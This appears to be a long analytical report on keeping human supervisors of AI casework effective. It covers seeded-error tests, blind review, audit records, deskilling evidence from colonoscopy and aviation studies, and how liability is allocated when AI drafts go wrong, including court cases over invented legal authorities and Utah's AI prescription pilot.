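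Each reviewer sees far too few seeded errors for a manager to judge individuals by the results. If ten reviewers saw four seeded errors each, a reviewer who caught three could have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 95%. If a manager disciplined the lowest scorer, it would mostly be for bad luck.

Testers should also avoid making errors noticeably more common, because people catch a larger share of errors when there are more of them. At an office that handles 2,000 cases a day, 40 planted cases over 20 working days would be one case in 1,000. If 2% of the ordinary cases were wrong, the planted ones would raise the number of errors from 800 to 840, which nobody would notice. A small law firm with 40 cases a month couldn't plant errors discreetly, and would learn more from a second review of its real work.

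Reid and colleagues propose another version that uses past cases. Experts with enough time and resources first establish the right answers, and the firm then compares these with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The difference is a rough measure of how much reviewers miss because of that workload.

### What airports have learned

Airport security has the most experience with this method. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener flags the bag, the software shows that the threat was a test and removes the picture so that the screener can check the actual contents. If the screener misses the threat, the software shows that immediately too.

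The United States switched its system off after the attacks of September 2001, partly because officials feared delays and panic, and began switching it back on in 2003. By then it had enlarged the library from about 200 images to about 2,400, which made them harder to memorise. Supervisors will likewise memorise faulty drafts if a firm keeps reusing the same dozen.

The tests have helped airports learn what affects performance. Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues found that screeners detected more of the inserted threats after computer-based training that adapted to their weaknesses. Using results from an international airport, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez reported in 2016 that detection fell when bags came quickly and the screener had been at the screen for more than about ten minutes. A regulator could likewise use seeded errors in casework to study spans of supervision. There is less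 evidence that inserting the images helps screeners find real weapons, which are too rare to provide a good comparison.

In 2015, undercover investigators in the United States reportedly got mock weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, screeners failed to find a fake bomb taped to an investigator's back, which no test of X-ray images could have predicted. Seeded errors test only the step where testers plant them. A fault planted in a finished draft, for example, won't show whether anyone notices that the machine asked the client the wrong questions.

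The following year, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the national data on inserted threats were incomplete because some airports had not submitted their results. An inspector should be suspicious of missing results, because the busiest offices have the least time to submit them and may also have the most problems to hide.

### Blind second review

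Seeded errors show whether reviewers find the faults that testers thought of. To find other faults, a second professional can review a random sample of real cases without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

Reviewers can be much less likely to disagree with an earlier answer when they see it first. In American radiology's main peer-review scheme, radiologists normally see the original report and disagree with it in about 3% of cases. Hani Abujudeh and colleagues had radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread abdominal scans without the original reports. They found major disagreements with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with the radiologist's own earlier report in 32%. The scans were difficult and the definitions of disagreement differed, so blinding doesn't explain the whole gap. A disagreement doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake, so a third professional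 should settle the important ones.

Blind review also helps estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose Ana and Ben separately review the same 1,000 drafts. Ana finds 24 errors and Ben finds 20. Ana's 24 include 12 of Ben's 20, which suggests that she catches about 60% of errors. If her 24 errors are 60% of the total, there were about 40. Together they found 32, so they both missed about eight.

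With so few errors, Ana's true catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The method also assumes that Ana is no more likely to catch an error Ben finds than any other. But both will find the obvious ones, so her true catch rate is probably lower than estimated, and more than eight errors probably remain. The estimate is worthless if Ben can see Ana's corrections.

The time needed depends on how much of the work the second person repeats. At the benefits office with 2,000 cases a day, checking 1% of the drafts again at eight minutes each would take less than three hours a day. Redoing those 20 cases from the original documents, at perhaps 40 minutes each, would take 13 hours, or about two more reviewers beyond the 45 needed for full review. Only the slower check can find facts that the machine left out of its summary, so an office might use it for a few cases and the quicker one for the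 rest.

### Recording a judgement first

A reviewer can also record their own answer before seeing the machine's. An inspector can then see how often the reviewer changed their answer, and a later check can show whether the changes were improvements. Unlike an agreement rate, this record distinguishes a reviewer who reached the machine's answer independently from one who copied it.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking them to make their own decision before seeing it. In an experiment with 199 people, published in 2021, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them least.

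Professionals who record an answer before seeing the AI's may become too attached to their own. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022 and found that those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. So recording an answer first may cause harm where the machine is much more accurate than the reviewer.

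Recording an answer did not make the radiologists slower, but they had to look at the X-ray anyway. A caseworker who had to make a first judgement in every case would lose most of the time the software saves, so it makes more sense to require one in a random 2 or 5% of cases, and in all those where a refusal would do serious harm.

If supervisors must record their own decision before seeing the machine's, they can easily get around the rule by typing "approve" every time. But they will then appear to disagree with every refusal the machine proposes and change their minds seconds later. An inspector can find this pattern in a few minutes.

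### The records an inspector needs

An inspector cannot run any of these tests if the firm keeps only the final document and the signature. The table lists what else the firm would have to store.

| Record | What an inspector can do with it |
|---|---|
| The machine's original output, with the software version and time | Redo a sample and measure the error rate before review |
| Every change the reviewer made, and the final decision | Calculate the override rate and separate real corrections from rewording |
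| The source documents, and a log of which ones the reviewer opened | See whether the reviewer looked at the evidence that contradicted the draft |
| Start and finish times for each case, including batch approvals | Find reviews too short to be real |
| Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | Look for repeated text and choose cases for interviews |
| Escalations, complaints, resubmissions and appeals, linked to the original case | Trace later corrections back to the reviewer and the software |
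| Each reviewer's daily caseload, targets, bonuses and warnings | See whether managers rewarded speed or punished disagreement |
| Seeded errors, blind reviews and first judgements, including abandoned tests | Recalculate the catch rate and check that nobody dropped bad results |

The system should write these records at the time and log any later edits. The firm must also record how it drew each sample, since a manager who can swap an awkward case for an easier one can produce almost any error rate. Better still, the inspector can choose the cases and add some seeded errors that the firm has never seen.

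Such detailed logs are also close surveillance of staff. Reviewers who fear that every slow morning will count against them may start working to look good in the log, so a firm should limit who can see individual results and use them mainly to judge the process.

The records must be kept for longer than it takes to discover errors. An independent reviewer overturned Cigna's denial of van Terheyden's claim seven months after his blood test. If Cigna had kept its logs for only six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act generally sets for high-risk systems, the evidence of how long its doctor spent on the claim might already have been gone.

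## How do supervisors stay competent when they rarely do the work?

A firm can use seeded errors and blind reviews to find out whether its supervisors catch mistakes this year, but not to predict whether the same people will still catch them after five years of approving drafts, or who will replace them when they retire.

Experienced professionals may lose a skill, while newcomers may never gain it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes lost skill as the easier problem to fix, at least in principle, because professionals can resume the practice that AI displaced. Lost skill is also easier to notice, since an experienced professional's earlier results provide a comparison that newcomers lack.

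### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software was introduced, the centres used it on some dates and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without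 AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If AI caused the whole drop, doctors working without it were missing adenomas in another 60 of every 1,000 patients. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 before. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was at least 60. However, they did not know the reason for the examination for more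 than a third of the patients, or how long the doctors had spent looking for adenomas.

Chance may also have played a part. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, as one would expect if its earlier rate was partly luck, although the rate fell at all four centres. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. One is that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, fell significantly. But doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas in the whole study, too few to rule out a change.

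Even if the drop was real, lack of practice probably didn't cause it. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, and people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to find a growth. A change in attention is more plausible. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved less across the image when software was marking growths. That habit may persist when the software is off.

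### Later evidence on lost skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) compared examination rooms in Japan with and without AI over three years.

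| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53 |
| When they worked without AI | On AI-free days, before and after it arrived | Before AI and after its removal | Throughout, in rooms without it |
| What they had to find | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma |
| Change in unaided detection | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% | No decline |

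Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial is evidence against a large loss but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the harm matters more to a supervisor who uses AI every day than to one who has stopped.

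Steady detection rates can also hide a problem. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. That would be a fault in how people work with AI rather than a loss of skill, but a hospital that tracked only the overall adenoma rate would notice neither problem.

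Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have estimated that pilots use automated systems for 90% of flight time. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes a test in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew by hand using only basic instruments. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, they averaged 3.2 on take-offs and 2.4 on holding patterns, although 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so the scores don't prove that their skills had declined.

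*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 randomly chosen pilots in which recent practice predicted how accurately they flew a manual approach better than total flying experience did. It also cites simulator research showing that pilots who rely on automation retain their aircraft-handling skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. This is a concern for supervisors because casework consists almost entirely of thinking.

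Gan and Gan also model why a sensible organisation might let its staff's skill fade. The better its software is at finding errors, the fewer extra errors skilled staff find, so the less it is worth spending on practice. In their invented example, an organisation with excellent software detects 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% for one with weaker software. But the first organisation stops routine practice, and when its software fails, its staff detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other. Keeping its staff able to detect at least half of errors when the software fails would raise its total costs by about 15%. In the model, stopping routine practice is rational even for an organisation that bears all the harm its errors cause.

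### How newcomers learn

Trainees have long learned by doing routine casework. A trainee solicitor drafts a debt claim, a senior colleague corrects it, and by the fiftieth claim the trainee notices at once that a contract has no payment date. Clients paid for much of this training. If they will now pay only the £120 that Garfield charged in the *Dispatches* comparison, the firm has to fund most of the trainee's hours itself, and a rival can hire the trainee after qualification.

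Newcomers who do fewer cases meet fewer unusual ones. If one file in 100 contains a particular trap, someone who drafts 600 files will meet it about six times, while someone who drafts 60 has a 55% chance of never meeting it. *Deskilling dilemma*, a paper on medical training, warns that doctors who see too few common cases early on fail to develop the pattern recognition that experts rely on. Reviewing machine drafts could expose a junior to far more cases than drafting would, but only if the junior can already tell when something is wrong.

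Experiments suggest that people learn less when AI gives them the answer. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students who practised with unrestricted GPT-4 over four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower on an exam without it. Students whose version gave hints but withheld answers showed no such drop. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI understood the material and debugged less well, particularly if they used the AI passively, and they did not save significant time.

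*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave some participants AI help with 12 fraction problems and then took it away. They went on to solve fewer problems and skip more than people who had worked alone. The experiments were short, and none of the participants were trainees in a licensed profession. The inexperienced doctors in Norway are a closer match. They found polyps in 39.5% of patients with AI, up from 31.9% beforehand. The figure was 36.3% after the software was removed, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, they found no clear improvement on the period before AI. The AI seems to have helped the doctors while they used it without teaching them much.

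Evidence on hiring is less direct. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University estimated from US payroll data that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Those jobs include software development and customer service, so the figure doesn't show that law firms or hospitals are training fewer people. Shortages of experienced supervisors in the professions are so far only a prediction.

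Concerns about training fewer people deserve to be taken seriously because the effects take years to appear. Suppose a firm has ten supervisors, a tenth of them leave each year, and a replacement takes eight years to train. If the firm halves its intake of trainees today, the number of supervisors won't fall for eight years. Five years after that, it will have about eight. If its output has doubled by then, each supervisor will have to oversee two and a half times as much work as today, and any new trainees will need another eight years before they can help.

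Academic publishing shows how senior reviewers can become the bottleneck. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers assess papers, and more senior "area chairs" weigh their reports and help decide which papers to accept. Gan and Gan report that submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, partly because of a new rule on reciprocal reviewing, but the number of area chairs rose by only 31.9%, so their average load went up from 11.6 papers to 14.1. ICLR could find more reviewers quickly, but a profession that has cut its intake may be short of both juniors and seniors.

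### Reserving cases for unaided work

One remedy is to have professionals do some cases without AI. Medicine and law have little evidence on how much practice people need, but aviation has been debating it for years. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights and, at least periodically, to let them do so for the whole departure and arrival. The captain decides when it is safe, considering the weather, traffic and fatigue. The guidance advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, also encourages practice but is more cautious, calling for a careful assessment of when pilots should do it on commercial flights.

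Neither document is binding, and encouragement alone may achieve little. The FAA had already urged airlines in 2013 to promote manual flying. Three years later, the Inspector General found that the agency could not tell whether pilots were flying manually more often. Two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. An employer that relies on professional discretion should at least record how often people practise.

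Unaided work is easier to make safe in an office than in an aircraft. A caseworker can decide a case from the original documents, then compare the decision with the machine's draft before anything goes out. The claimant loses only time, and the caseworker gets immediate feedback. At the benefits office with 45 reviewers, if each reviewer spent 40 minutes a week on one such case, the total would be 30 hours a week, or about one extra reviewer. An inspector could also use the results as the independent check they need on the machine's error rate.

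One case a week would be far too few for trainees. They need to draft most of their early cases themselves, with AI giving hints or commenting afterwards, and their employer has to accept the extra hours as part of training.

Working some cases without AI may not be enough to keep supervisors competent. In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI about half the time, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the cause was inattention, more unaided cases may not help unless somebody also measures the results.

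### Simulation and tests

Aviation has binding minimums for recent practice. *Pilot qualification*, a US federal regulation in the eCFR, bars airline pilots from flying passengers or cargo as required crew unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. American nuclear regulations are stricter. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, pass an operating test every year, and complete 40 hours under supervision after a lapse.

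These rules ensure some practice, but skill at a drill does not always transfer to the job. The Inspector General cites a NASA study in which pilots' trained responses to emergencies did not carry over well to less predictable situations. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during evaluations. The FAA now recommends unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

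Casework is easy to simulate because every firm has closed files whose outcomes it knows. An immigration firm could give its solicitors the original documents from an old case and see whether they find the exception that won the appeal. It could also give them ten rare cases in a week, when real work might bring one a year. For skills that depend on questioning people, though, someone has to play the client. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice beat traditional clinical training for specific medical skills, but caution that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases met in ordinary work.

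Professionals also need regular tests without AI, because neither their confidence nor their results with AI show what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people scored higher with AI than they did afterwards without it. In the later stage, those who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, although people who ask for help may be weaker to begin with.

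In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. Routine work often produces too few results to judge one person. Even the Polish study had too few examinations per doctor to measure individual changes reliably. A test can include dozens of faulty files in one day, which gives a clearer result and allows a comparison with the same person's score two years earlier. A test measures the ability to find errors, but candidates who know they are being tested will look harder than usual, so seeded errors are a better measure of how often they find errors in daily work.

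### Rotation and a qualification in supervision

With rotation, supervisors would do ordinary casework for a longer spell, perhaps a month each year. This might break habits of inattention better than an occasional unaided case. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after a period away from AI, but this is weak evidence because the trial did not test rotation. Rotation also takes the most experienced reviewers off review, so a firm with only two of them would probably do better with weekly cases.

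The case for a separate qualification in supervising AI is stronger, because watching a system is a different skill from doing its work. A 1994 safety study found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 American airline accidents. Yet two decades later, the Inspector General reviewed 19 airline simulator plans and found that only five specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors did not know how to assess monitoring except by listening to what pilots called out. In medicine, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely.

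Attending a course isn't enough. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had all taken one and still followed much of the flawed advice. A useful qualification would require candidates to find realistic errors, including omissions, and show they know when to stop the system. It should also supplement a professional licence, because somebody who understands language models but has never handled a deportation case won't know which missing fact matters.

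### Skills that can safely lapse

Professions have always given up some skills. Van de Sande and colleagues describe what happened in Poland as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other tasks, such as examining hidden parts of the bowel. They compare this to calculators and autopilot. The comparison is fair in principle, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

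Casework can also usually wait, which weakens the analogy with aviation. A pilot must take over immediately when the autopilot fails, but a solicitor whose drafting software fails can often wait until tomorrow or ask a colleague. Firms therefore have less reason to keep every solicitor fast at unaided drafting. A few people at each firm could keep that skill for longer failures and urgent deadlines.

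The more common danger is that the software keeps working but gets something wrong. Supervisors can therefore let a skill lapse if they don't need it to notice mistakes and someone else can do the task when the software fails. A solicitor can forget how to format a court bundle or calculate daily interest by hand, since a simple program can check both. But the solicitor still has to know roughly how much interest a £5,000 debt should earn in a year, or a figure ten times too high will look normal.

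Supervisors also need to know what a complete case looks like, how to question a client whose account doesn't fit the documents, and which exceptions could change the result. They must be able to reach a decision from the original evidence, even if slowly. Otherwise they can check whether a draft is consistent with itself, but not whether it is right.

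## Who answers when a supervised machine gets a case wrong?

In most professions, a named person answers for a machine's mistake. When AI only advises, most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. English solicitors are likewise accountable for work that AI prepared.

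Holding the supervising professional responsible has practical advantages. A solicitor who could lose her licence over a bad claim form has a reason to read it, and if she doesn't, the regulator can discipline her. English law firms must also carry indemnity insurance, so a client who loses money through a firm's negligence can usually get compensation. But the person best placed to check a case isn't always the one who should pay for an error or take the blame.

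### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone is the main objection to holding one person responsible. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, protecting the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand.

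The ten hurried reviewers at the benefits office would be in this position. Each would review 200 decisions a day, four of them wrong. In Lijo's model, even a conscientious reviewer with 1.8 minutes per case would miss about 2.8 of those four each day, or about 700 a year. Disciplining that reviewer would do little for claimants, because the office decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

Suppliers can also protect themselves by contract. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, notes that the clinician on the ward carries legal risks that the manufacturer often disclaims.

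Blaming the professional is fairer when they had enough time and documents to find the error and the power to stop the case. By that standard, the lawyers in recent English decisions have little excuse.

### Lawyers who filed invented law

In March 2026, a High Court judge asked Pinsent Masons what power the court had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI tool, which produced the text of an insolvency rule that does not exist. Mullen documented what happened next unusually well in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), using the firm's emails and 59 pages of AI transcripts.

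The senior associate had once looked for such a power herself and failed to find it, but she assumed that her junior had succeeded. The supervising partner didn't check the rule and replied that the draft letter looked "good to go". The associate then gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already approved it. Two qualified supervisors had cleared an invented rule that either could have checked in minutes on a free government website. When the judge couldn't find the rule, the firm sent a second misleading letter, also drafted with AI, which passed the text off as a summary.

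Judge Mullen accepted that neither supervisor had known about the AI or meant to mislead the court, but held that both should have checked the text. The judge criticised them by name and left further investigation to the SRA, to which the firm had already reported itself. The judge did not name the junior, who had ignored the tool's warnings, because that would have required giving the junior a chance to respond. Both supervisors had an easy opportunity to prevent the error, which sets the case apart from a crumple zone, though it may look like one. The firm, rather than the individuals, agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs.

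The court was applying a principle from the 2025 decision in *Ayinde* that a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research must check it, just as they would check a trainee's work. Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave that judgment, added that courts would ask whether managing partners and heads of chambers had taken practical steps to prevent misuse.

Other judges have faulted supervisors. In *Munir*, a solicitor signed a claim form containing false authorities after a part-time trainee drafted the grounds. He asked the Upper Tribunal not to report him to the SRA, but the judge held that his failure to supervise made a referral necessary, the Law Gazette reported. In another case, a judge referred the firm as well as two solicitors, according to *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* in Solicitor News.

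A disciplinary tribunal imposed the heaviest penalty in 2026, when it struck off a registered foreign lawyer. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) reports that he had used invented citations while defending himself before the tribunal. ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator* reports that the tribunal gave great weight to his repeated use of them. He was already before it because of a criminal conviction, so his case is a poor guide to the penalty for one unchecked citation.

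The threat of sanctions has not stopped lawyers from citing fake cases. After *Munir*, the legal news site Mondaq put the number of reported incidents in England and Wales at around fifty. Nobody knows how many more there would have been without the threat. But the Pinsent Masons associate had never heard of AI hallucinations, and fear of punishment can't make people look for a danger they don't know about. They need training, which is mostly the firm's job.

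These decisions are also a weak test of Elish's objection, because an invented rule is one of the easiest errors to find. They give little guidance on how a court should treat a solicitor whose machine-made summary left out a covenant.

### What mock jurors punish

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist who misses something that AI found. In their 2025 study, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. A later experiment with 282 people varied how the radiologist had worked. In the table, the first study's figures come from AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, and the later experiment's figures come from *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

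| What the mock jurors read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| **First study** | |
| AI flagged a brain bleed; the radiologist missed it | 72.9% |
| Both missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI flagged the bleed, but jurors learned that half its flags are false | 48.8% |
| AI flagged a lung cancer; the radiologist missed it | 78.7% |
| Both missed the cancer | 63.5% |
| **Second study** | |
| AI flagged a bleed; the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag | 74.7% |
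| AI flagged a bleed; the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the flag | 52.9% |

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports Bernstein's conclusion that when radiologists miss something AI correctly found, it "could be worse for them" than missing it without AI. The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, since a warning should make a careful doctor look again. But a jury hears only about the warning that was right, not the false alarms the same doctor correctly dismissed. Once jurors knew how common false alarms were, they no longer held the AI's flag against the radiologist.

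Liability can therefore encourage doctors to defer to the machine. A doctor may be sued for dismissing a correct warning, but accepting a false one usually just leads to another scan. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests. Doctors may also face liability for not using AI once its use becomes standard care.

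In the second experiment, reading the scan twice made the radiologist look more careful, but the patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. A hospital might adopt double reading to reduce its legal risk without knowing whether it reduces errors.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for doctors who agree with AI. They asked people to imagine deciding a lawsuit over a dose of chemotherapy that had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

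| Dose the doctor gave | Rating if AI had recommended it | Rating if AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, judged by 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual, judged by the same group | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| Standard, judged by 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| Unusual, judged by the same group | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among the Americans, the AI's support added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Among the German doctors, who stood in for the experts German courts appoint, the AI's support made a statistically significant difference only when the dose was unusual.

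Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. This is reassuring for hospitals that want doctors to follow AI, but less so for patients who depend on doctors to overrule it. The evidence comes from short written scenarios about three medical cases, without opposing lawyers or expert witnesses, so real verdicts could differ.

### Six ways to allocate responsibility

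The professional, the firm and the developer can each prevent different errors. The table compares holding each of them liable individually, splitting liability among them, imposing it without proof of carelessness (strict liability), and requiring insurance.

| Rule | Errors it can help prevent | Behaviour it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professional answers | Errors visible in the file, if there is time to read it | Careful reading, but also deference to the machine | The professional may control neither the software nor the caseload |
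| The firm answers | Those caused by overwork, poor training or unsuitable software | Hiring enough reviewers and testing tools | The firm may still discipline staff for problems it caused |
| The developer answers | Faults that recur across many cases | Testing and repair, but also broad disclaimers | The developer may not know how a firm uses the tool |
| They share liability by fault | Those within each party's control | Keeping records of who did what | Clients may wait years while the parties argue |
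| Strict liability | Any that the liable party can prevent at reasonable cost | Counting the client's full loss when deciding how much to check | Some useful services may become too expensive |
| Compulsory insurance | Few directly, unless insurers demand better checks | Good supervision, if it lowers the premium | A flat premium charges careful and careless firms the same |

For most casework, the firm should be the first to pay. It chooses the software, sets the caseload and can insure against mistakes, and the client then has to pursue only one organisation. Employers are already generally liable for their employees' negligence, but a client who must prove negligence may need logs that only the firm holds.

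Strict liability would remove that difficulty and could also change how many reviewers a firm hires. The benefits office in the earlier example had no financial reason to check its decisions when it counted only its own hour on each appeal. If it had to compensate claimants for the other nine hours, it would have a reason to employ 24 reviewers.

A firm that has compensated a client can try to recover the money from the developer, but the contract may prevent this. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told AJMC (2026) that he suspects developers will be better placed to "immunize themselves from liability".

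Having a professional supervise the machine may also help its developer. Under an American rule called the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that the doctrine works differently when AI assists a clinician than when it advises patients directly. If courts give developers similar protection whenever a clinician is involved, a developer could benefit from having a reviewer even if the reviewer catches no errors.

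The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software they put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by faulty software might therefore have a claim, but a plumber who lost £2,000 because of a badly drafted debt claim would have to rely on other law.

### Utah's liability terms

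Utah's original agreement with Doctronic made the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its system. It left patients free to sue and required Doctronic to protect the state's regulators against claims arising from the pilot. But Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability, as Michelle Mello pointed out in March 2026 (Stanford Law School, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). An injured patient might have had to get that disclaimer set aside before a court would consider the renewal.

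Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Mello did not want the state to dismiss the pilot "out of hand". In June, she told Marketplace that courts had not settled whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to rule on it (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

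Utah has since tightened the terms, which its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now lists in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Companies in the state's pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Before enrolling a patient, they must have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or insure themselves. Every prescription also goes out under a named doctor's licence.

The ban on broad disclaimers largely addresses Mello's criticism. The insurance requirement is weaker, because a company that insures itself can pay only while it has money. Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy, but if one renewal in 100,000 led to a $400,000 payout, claims would average $4 per renewal, as much as the company charges.

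The named doctor's position is less clear. Once the pilot moves to sampling, most prescriptions will carry the name of a doctor who hasn't read them. In the original agreement, the state's licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor whose only involvement was being the named prescriber. Yet the AI office now tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Its list of changes to the contract doesn't mention the promise.

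That list includes a change to the first phase. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can move on, much as Dinsmore reported, so the signed agreement is out of date on this point.

Sparing a doctor's licence over a renewal she never saw is reasonable, but without that risk, her name on the prescription gives her little reason to supervise the system. The AI office says doctors either approve a refill directly or set the protocol that the software follows. The state could therefore hold the named doctor accountable for the protocol, provided she has the power to change it and to stop the software.

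### Licensing the machine

Some experts want regulators to assess the software itself as they would a new doctor. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman has called for a licensing framework for AI because these tools increasingly do clinicians' work. He told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". The state's AI office says its agreements do not license AI companies to practise a profession.

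Slides that the State of Utah presented to its medical board outline four possible long-term models:

- **Collaborative practice:** the AI works under a doctor's oversight.
- **Physician licensure:** the FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division enforces the rules afterwards.
- **Clinical trials:** the AI must produce evidence from structured, monitored trials.
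- **Lifecycle management:** regulators watch for harm, bias and changes in performance for as long as the software is in use.

Officials described each of the four models in only a few words and asked the board to help evaluate them. A regulator could combine the models, for instance by requiring a trial before release and monitoring afterwards. But only collaborative practice identifies a professional who would answer for the AI's work, and none of the four specifies who would compensate a patient.

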